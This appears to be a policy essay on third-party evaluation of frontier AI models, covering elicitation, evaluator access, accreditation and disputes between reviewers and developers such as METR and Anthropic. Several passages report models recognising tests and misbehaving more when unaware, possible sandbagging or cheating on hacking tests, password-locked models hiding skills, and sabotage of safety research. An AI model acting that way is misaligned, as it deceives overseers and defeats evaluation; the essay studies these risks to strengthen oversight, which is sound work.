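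Elicitation takes a different skill. On one test of AI research, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with Anthropic's standard tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the model scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort. Anthropic also found that some versions saved during training were better at biology and others at hacking, so it counted the highest score from any of them. An outsider given only one version and basic tools could easily have underestimated the model.

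Even recomputing a score can be harder than it sounds. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it. The company thought there was little risk of the model influencing its own results, and found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. A careful reviewer would still want to see the model's changes to the testing code, which a table of scores doesn't show.

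No single specialist can do all five checks, and a team that can is expensive. A developer also has to work out whether people who claim these skills have them, and formal accreditation could help.

### How many attempts the model gets

A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task, a detail developers often mention only in passing. Suppose the invented model that solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, below its developer's 50% threshold, has a 0.3 chance of solving each exercise on any one attempt.

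Suppose the model instead gets five attempts at each exercise, and an exercise counts as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the model has about an 83% chance of success. With only two attempts, the chance is 51%, just above the threshold.

Repeated attempts at the same exercise may not be independent. At the extreme, the model might always solve the same 12 exercises and never solve the other 28, so it would score 30% however often it tried. A record of one attempt per exercise is equally consistent with this case and with independent attempts.

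Readers of a report can easily overlook how many attempts a model had at each task. Anthropic wrote in one sentence that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym, two tests of hacking. The model was allowed 30 attempts at each task on the first test and one on the second. A model that had a one in ten chance of solving each task on a single attempt would solve about 96% of tasks if it had 30 independent attempts. Anthropic labelled both figures correctly, but a reader who didn't know the notation could think that the two tests differed only in difficulty.

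Choosing the right number of attempts requires knowing the danger being tested. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again. A novice in a laboratory might spend weeks on each attempt and not know which of five sets of instructions was correct. A security specialist might therefore insist on many attempts, while a biologist might accept a few.

Finding the problem takes much less access than most of the checks in the table. An expert committee member or a methodology reviewer could spot it if the developer's paper gave the number of attempts. If the records included several attempts at each exercise, a statistician could recompute the score. If the developer ran only one attempt at each, somebody would have to run the model again. METR, a government institute or a security-cleared laboratory could do that with black-box access. The EU's AI Office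 receives at least five random samples from each test, but those may not include repeated attempts at the same exercise, so it might have to ask for more. A critic who saw only the published 30% could do no more than raise the question.

### Models that recognise tests

More attempts won't help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

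Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model questions about which was which. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. Opus 4.6, released in February, scored highest, so the strongest models of late 2026 are probably better still.

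The exact scores depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model, as earlier researchers did, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The study also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

Some evidence suggests that checking certain claims requires more than black-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

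A pass is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time, and a safe model always passes. A safe model is then ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. But if the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82% of the time. A safe model is now only about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass.

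*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument formally, without assuming that the model is scheming. Black-box tests can miss how a model responds to inputs that are rare in tests but common in real use, such as abusive language from users.

Reading a model's reasoning only partly shows whether it can recognize a test. Britain's AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Yet when AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5, so counting the remarks alone would have made the problem seem to be shrinking.

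Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to activations because these may show that a model recognises a test even if it writes nothing about it. Using internal signals, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Developers can also suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that if a company's own testers use such a method, outside evaluators should normally get an equivalent. That seems fair, and it would spare evaluators from having to justify each request from scratch.

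Apollo also says that evaluators should assume recognition *always* materially affects black-box results, which goes further than the evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats evaluation awareness as several distinct things and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one they measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that how a model frames a test in its reasoning affects its behaviour, so a single overall rate of awareness is a poor guide. A model that recognises a hacking exercise might try as hard as usual, cheat, or deliberately underperform, which is the worry for a rule-out claim.

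### When time or information ran out

Outside tests of Opus 4.6 show how little a reviewer may be able to conclude. AISI had access to an early version for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. It warned, however, that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, that a model might commit sabotage extremely rarely, and that the model's ability to recognise tests complicated the results.

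Apollo Research received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take too long. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

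Apollo reported high levels of these remarks, while AISI found them in only 2.3% of interactions. Both results could be right, because the two organisations used different tests and may have had different versions of the model. With more time, they could have run each other's tests to check.

Such short access was not unusual. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is well short of the 20 business days that even AL1 assumes. Apollo also worried that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect its ability to recognise tests.

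In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days. Mowshowitz still expected proper testing would have supported the release. That may well be right, but the outside tests could not establish it.

### Why access is not evidence

By September 2026, several AI companies had promised outside evaluators much deeper access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, discusses how to make sure the results are useful. Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 but reached no conclusion, which illustrates the title's point. Citing Apollo's involvement as reassurance would therefore have misled people. Anthropic avoided this by publishing Apollo's own summary.

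*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests three questions that help distinguish access from evidence: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult science questions, which people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

The same questions apply to embedded evaluators. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and an evaluator spends three months in its offices reading messages and interviewing staff. The evaluator might learn a lot about the company's honesty, but the visit provides little evidence for the claim unless somebody has tested how much the model helps novices, or examined such a test.

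An evaluator could avoid this by deciding before the work starts which step of the argument to check, and then requesting the access that step requires.

### The security risks of wider access

Developers have reason to hesitate before giving outsiders more access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven security risks. An intruder might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Somebody might leak information by accident, an attacker might steal an evaluator's password, or an account might stay open after the work ends.

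The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk in their ratings. Sending the model prompts and seeing test data carry the least overall, although their rating for the danger of accidentally exposing test data is high. Prompts still carry some risk, since researchers have used them to steal part of a commercial language model.

One of Hurel and colleagues' examples comes close to outside evaluation. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. But most of the examples have nothing to do with evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative. The examples support taking precautions more than refusing access.

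Many of the precautions are ordinary. Developers can screen evaluators, require a second form of identification at login, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and set accounts to expire automatically. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

Reviewers could run deeper tests in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that limits what each side can see or copy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens, who calls it a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

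Some precautions can weaken the review. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries, which would help detect theft. But the logs could show the developer the test questions, which might then end up in its next model's training data. For this reason, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as well as developers. One compromise would be to record who connected, when, and how much data left the system, and to let a third party open the full log only if something looked wrong.

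## Accreditation and certification of evaluators

Before a developer gives an outside team access to an unreleased model, it has to judge whether the team is competent. Readers of the team's report have to make the same judgment with less information. In many older industries, people making this judgment can rely on accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that an organisation is competent for a defined task.

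A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can be assessed against a published standard of competence. An accreditation body sends assessors, who watch the staff work and compare their records with the standard. The laboratory then tests the water company's samples. A household that knows no chemistry can rely on the result if each step was sound.

For AI, the evaluator corresponds to the laboratory and the developer to the water company. The chain currently fails at its first step because there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

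Accreditation means that an organisation is competent to do particular tasks, such as a named test. Certification can apply to a person or a management system. A certified person has shown a skill, often by passing an exam. A company with a certified management system has procedures for something, such as managing AI risk, and follows them. A developer could have a certified management system, checked by an accredited firm with certified staff, and still have a dangerous model.

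### What the main standards would establish

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the relevant standards. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists the standard that applies to each kind of organisation. The table shows how four standards apply to the invented developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, below a threshold of 50%.

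| Standard | Applies to | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The evaluator can run this test properly and state its uncertainty | Whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and whether 50% is the right line |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that check claims | A competent, impartial body checked the developer's claim under set rules | Whether the rules demanded good enough evidence |
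| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | The developer has procedures for managing AI risk and follows them | How well this model can hack |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify others under 42001 | The firm's auditors know enough about AI to check those procedures | How well this model can hack |

ISO/IEC 17025 would help most with the score itself. It requires laboratories to validate their methods, estimate uncertainty and keep records that let someone else retrace a result. An evaluator that did all this would probably have noticed a faulty automatic grader. The standard is less suited to elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full ability. A laboratory usually earns accreditation for listed tests by showing that it can repeat them reliably, whereas evaluators doing elicitation keep changing their methods until the model stops improving.

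ISO/IEC 17029 fits METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports more closely. It separates verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about the future is plausible. A reviewer could verify that a model solved 12 of 40 exercises but could only validate the claim that it won't enable a serious attack, so even an accredited reviewer would be vouching for that claim's plausibility. The reviewer also needs a programme that specifies what evidence to demand, and no agreed programme exists for threshold claims.

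An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides the least evidence about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, though developers can already get one. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited firm had certified it. An auditor checking Anthropic's procedures could confirm that it had a process for assessing risk. The auditor would probably not have found the flaws METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, because a company can follow its procedures and still ask a bad question.

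### Proficiency testing

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, each measures it without seeing the others' results, and the organiser compares the results. A laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why.

AI evaluators could do this with a model whose ability the organiser already knows. The organiser might train an open model until it has a 60% chance of solving each of 40 hacking exercises, then train it to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have built such "password-locked" models to study elicitation. Each evaluator would get an identical copy without the password and try to find out what the model can do.

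The right answer would be about 24 exercises, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 from chance alone. An evaluator that reported 22 would be well within the normal range, but one that reported 12 would be 3.9 standard deviations too low. Laboratories conventionally treat a result more than two standard deviations from the right answer as a warning and more than three as a failure.

Using the participants' average as the right answer, as organisers do in some fields, would be a mistake here. If every evaluator used the same weak tools and reported about 12, they would all pass.

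Organisers could test methodology reviewers too, by sending them an invented risk report with planted flaws and counting how many they found. The planted flaws would give organisers a known answer to score reviewers against. Accuracy bonuses in Gujarat were possible because there was a known answer, which judgments about AI risk usually lack.

Evaluators would probably try harder than usual if they knew they were being tested, so an accreditor could, with a developer's help, send some of them a disguised test model during ordinary work. Passing would still be imperfect evidence of an evaluator's ability, since a skill hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a capable model is deliberately concealing.

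### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to develop a market in independent checks on AI systems generally, not just the most advanced models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals and leave the others for later.

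According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is now doing the preparatory work. BCS said the first year's work would include a code of ethics and a skills framework, leading towards professional certification. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

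Certifying individuals is a sensible way to build a profession, but it would do little to help check threshold claims. Checking one usually takes a team, and certifying each member wouldn't show that they could do the job together. The roadmap's measurement work may be more relevant. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes leading roles in that work for the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute, which would be natural organisers of a proficiency test.

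### Notified bodies in the European Union

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to check certain products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, notified bodies will assess some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices. The developer and the AI Office decide whether a general-purpose model has crossed a risk threshold, and notified bodies have no role in that decision. The Commission's planned scoring system for external evaluators is more relevant to general-purpose models.

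Even so, the notified bodies show that such a system takes a long time to build. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges delays in the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessment. The first European standard written to support the Act, on quality management, was approved only in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

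The EU has therefore postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027, leaving too little time to designate the bodies and then assess the products. Its members have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the dates support their concern.

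The final regulation allows bodies already designated under certain other product laws to assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the rules for embedded systems apply, so these bodies will need a new designation to continue.

### American proposals to license reviewers

Several American proposals would have governments license or designate private reviewers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, the group that sponsored California's bill, describes the basic model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under this model, government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies choose whether to take part.

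| Proposal | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency designate IVOs, which companies may choose to use | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors register before checking AI companies' compliance with state law | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Orders a study of an IVO framework | Signed in April 2026 |
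| Connecticut HB 5222 | Includes a voluntary IVO pilot | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Would have CAISI, now CAISSI, license IVOs to oversee frontier models | Discussion draft published in June 2026 |

Of the enacted schemes, California's designation is the closest to accreditation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, and independence from the companies it assesses. An independent verification organization (IVO) can charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, so the IVO can't receive a bonus for a favourable verdict. The developer can still hire a more lenient IVO next time.

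An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to seek out a lenient certifier. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a court would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model. The developer's opponent could have rebutted the presumption, but even an easy certificate would have been valuable. The enacted law is a clear improvement because it makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit without letting it settle the case.

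The registry mainly lists auditors. They must disclose any accreditations but don't need one, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. Their reports must describe gaps in the evidence and access they received. But the law only requires them to give the report to the company, so the public may never see it.

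It is unclear how much of METR's work would count. The law covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether a company had done so would probably qualify, but an independent test of a model's hacking ability might not.

The federal draft comes closest to dealing with threshold decisions. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an IVO would monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk and alert the US Attorney General and participating states' attorneys general to violations or imminent threats. The attorneys general could then go to court. However, the licences would come from an agency whose leadership and publications have come under political pressure, so an evaluator that criticised a model the government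 liked could reasonably worry about losing its licence.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997, which allowed PIP to sell its implants across the EU.

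TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. They never examined its business records or had its implants tested. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. The inspectors might have found it much sooner by checking purchase records, because PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made.

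PIP deceived TÜV too, and the rules did not clearly require TÜV to do more. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French and German courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. But patients and surgeons had good reason to think an official certificate meant someone had checked what was in the implants.

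An auditor who certifies a developer's management system is in much the same position as TÜV. An evaluator who tests the model is in a better position, but a dishonest developer could still supply a weaker version or withhold worrying transcripts. After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. An accreditor could similarly require AI evaluators to choose their own samples of test records and confirm that the version they tested is the one the developer uses.

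### Whether to accredit evaluators now

Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent reviewer or claim that no qualified one exists. It would also give a regulator a list from which to assign evaluators at random. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certifications with endorsements for particular specialties. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. A lenient evaluator could then lose its accreditation, and with it more than one client.

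Opponents can fairly say that the methods aren't ready. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to California's laws because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. A standard based on the best hacking tests of 2024 would be of little use now because leading models get nearly perfect scores on some of them. Accrediting evaluators' skills instead of fixed tests would help, but the accreditor would need staff who could recognise good elicitation, and those people are scarce.

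Accreditation is a burden for small nonprofits. ANAB, an American accreditation body, notes that ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of any size. But writing procedures, hosting assessors and keeping the required records would take a much larger share of staff time at a 30-person organisation than at a big accounting firm. California's registry also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. Accountants have long experience of auditing controls, but little of finding abilities that a model doesn't readily show.

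The PIP case is a good reason to keep any accreditation narrow. An accreditor could reasonably confirm that an evaluator can run certain tests, protect secrets and manage conflicts of interest. Accreditation should not imply that the evaluator can reliably tell whether a model is safe, because nobody has shown that any evaluator can. Unaccredited groups should also stay free to publish, since they may be the first to notice that an approved method no longer works.

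Proficiency tests are the best place to start. They require only a model with a planted ability that the organiser knows about, not agreement on one correct method. A small nonprofit could show its skill without first building a large compliance department. If established evaluators missed the planted ability, it would be much better to find out before certifying them.

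## What happens when reviewer and developer disagree

A skilled, accredited evaluator may conclude that a model has crossed a risk threshold while its developer concludes that it hasn't. The evaluator's powers then determine whether the disagreement affects the model.

### From private advice to a veto

The table lists a reviewer's possible powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | Who has something like it in December 2026 |
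| --- | --- | --- |
| Private advice | Tell the developer what is wrong | CAISSI, NNSA, and testers whose findings appear only in a developer's own documents |
| Public dissent | Tell everyone else | METR at Anthropic, Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, Britain's AISI |
| Duty to answer | Make the developer respond with reasons | No American reviewer; an alert from the EU's scientific panel obliges the AI Office, not the developer, to act or close it |
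| Delay | Hold up a release or training run for a fixed time | No outside evaluator; the US government has obtained a staged release by asking |
| Veto | Stop a model until the reviewer is satisfied | The European Commission, after several legal steps |

No private evaluator has the near-veto power that the US government used in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models.

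Some arrangements fall between private advice and public dissent. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model then awaiting release. It thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these observations, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in the model's system card. METR posted the summary on 9 November. It could have refused to approve a misleading version, but it didn't control the wording or the timing.

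METR's October review publicly disagreed with another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

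A developer could give a reviewer more power by contract, without a new law. Gyges argues that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract might require the company to wait ten days after receiving a written objection, and the auditor could go to court if it didn't.

### The dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold

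In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July.

If a model had crossed the threshold, the clearest consequence would have been a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report, rather than a pause. But the review was required only if Anthropic itself concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, so METR's opposite view did not trigger one.

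The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review anyway. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

Although METR was already studying the company's research, a mandatory review of the whole August report would have added to that work. METR's *Updates* lists only two reviews of the report, on misalignment and automated research. A full review would also have covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was. The Next Web reported that safeguards against helping people make biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

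METR's view became public long after people had started using the models:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 July | Last day covered by Anthropic's risk report |
| 12 August | METR begins its study at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report |
| 29 October | METR's study ends |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view |

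METR's verdict appeared 113 days after the date it concerned. Customers were already using one of the models, Mythos 5. Another, which the report called Model 2, was for use only inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A warning about Model 2 would have been most useful before staff used it to develop its successors. METR's study already included an early version of Mythos 5.2.

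There is no public sign that METR's verdict led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed or to restrict a model. Anthropic's filing to investors shows that its position had already changed. METR may have influenced that change privately, but companies can also be sued for misleading investors, which is a good reason to word a securities filing carefully.

METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, so it is debatable whether anything should have changed. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or sidestep a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway. Honouring it is the better policy for an early warning threshold, which is meant to trigger closer scrutiny before the danger arrives, and the extra scrutiny would have been a small burden on Anthropic.

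### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which would cover models like Model 2.

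The law doesn't require an outside review or specify what happens if a reviewer disagrees with the developer. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A reviewer's dissent could therefore give California's attorney general a reason to investigate. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic would probably have that defence for its statement "not yet by a factor of 2", because its private central estimate was just below 2.

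New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law gives an outside reviewer power over a model's release.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight it calls for:

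1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The fourth layer comes closest to a duty to answer. A reviewer could show the board committee evidence the company had redacted from the public report, and the directors could demand an explanation from management. But the external auditor's task is to assess the controls, and a company with excellent monitoring could still be wrong about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The pledge doesn't clearly cover a dispute over that question.

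The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details of the White House's voluntary testing framework. If the government and a developer disagreed under that framework, outsiders might never hear about it.

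A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. That is true, but a company that doesn't share its reviewer's worry has no reason to throttle its model. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary disclosures were good but relying on their goodwill wasn't enough.

### What the federal proposals would change

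The main American proposals differ over who could stop a model and what they would have to show.

| Proposal | Outside review | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Licensed private organisations monitor frontier models | Federal or state attorneys general could go to court over violations or imminent threats |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Evaluators that need no licence | The government, if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
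| Dario Amodei's November plan | Compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside companies | The government could block risky training |
| Demis Hassabis's plan | An industry-funded body tests models up to 30 days before release | Would depend on the powers the body received |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, from The Next Web, reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

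METR's November finding would have been almost irrelevant under the bill's standard for blocking a model. METR thought the model had plausibly crossed the threshold and that the risk was low, so the government could not have used its review to show an imminent catastrophe. Because a court order of this kind is suited to emergencies, an early warning needs a different response, such as an obligation to add safeguards or submit to closer review.

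Amodei went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides the powers in the table, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. His suspicion is reasonable because a large company can absorb compliance costs that might ruin a small one. But Congress could apply the rules only to developers of the most capable models, and a wait would also be expensive for Anthropic.

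METR published its findings 85 days after starting its study at Anthropic. A 90-day wait beginning on the same day would have left the company five days to respond, while a 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished collecting evidence. If Congress chose the shorter period, evaluators would need to be inside the company and know what they planned to measure before the wait began.

### Advisory or binding

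The best argument for making a reviewer's decisions binding is that publicity can come too late and may have no effect. Anthropic lost little by disagreeing with METR for the 12 weeks between the two reports. A reviewer who could delay the use of a model would at least get an answer while it still mattered.

A reviewer with a veto would also block some safe models by mistake. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 models in a year and one has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the reviewer flags 90% of models that have crossed the threshold and 10% of those that haven't, it will on average correctly flag 0.9 models and wrongly flag 1.9. A false alarm from an advisory reviewer leads to an argument, but one from a reviewer with a veto could keep a safe and useful model from hospitals or people defending computer networks.

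If two evaluators made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut false findings from 1.9 to 0.19 a year, while reducing correct ones only from 0.9 to 0.81. Real evaluators share methods and assumptions, so the improvement would be smaller.

A reviewer with more power would also face more pressure. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although the company could decline individual requests. Anthropic might have given less access to an evaluator that could stop its training runs. A reviewer whose decisions were binding would therefore need legal power to demand evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the redacted evidence once, but it would be a clumsy way to review every model.

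Giving a private AI evaluator's verdict the force of law could give developers more reason to seek out a lenient evaluator, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. Credit ratings created a similar incentive. American regulators used to write private agencies' ratings into their rules, so a rating could determine whether some investors were allowed to buy a bond, and issuers had even more reason to seek out a generous agency. After the financial crisis, Congress told regulators to remove those references.

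A veto would also blur legal responsibility. After a disaster, the developer could point to the reviewer's approval, and victims might sue the reviewer, as patients with PIP breast implants sued the certifier TÜV. After a wrongful refusal, the developer might sue. METR, which has about 35 staff, could hardly defend itself against both kinds of lawsuit. An advisory system leaves responsibility with the developer, and a developer that ignored a specific written warning would find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

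To make sure its objections are heard, a private evaluator should be able to demand a reasoned answer from the developer and start a short delay. The delay should end automatically unless a regulator extends it. The power to stop a company from selling a model should belong to the regulator, and a court should be able to review the regulator's decisions.

### Who has to prove what

METR's judgment about Anthropic remained uncertain even after weeks of unusual access. When the evidence is that ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Neither side would have met it here, whether Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold or METR had to show that Anthropic was above it.

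The right burden of proof depends on what a finding would trigger. Suppose missing a real crossing does nine times as much harm as wrongly treating a model as over the threshold. If the chance of a crossing is *p*, caution is worthwhile when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, caution is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50%.

An extra review or tighter security costs much less than halting a company's largest training run. A 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold could therefore justify the first two but not a halt. Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, and the harm from a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, but the comparison shows why different responses should require different standards of proof.

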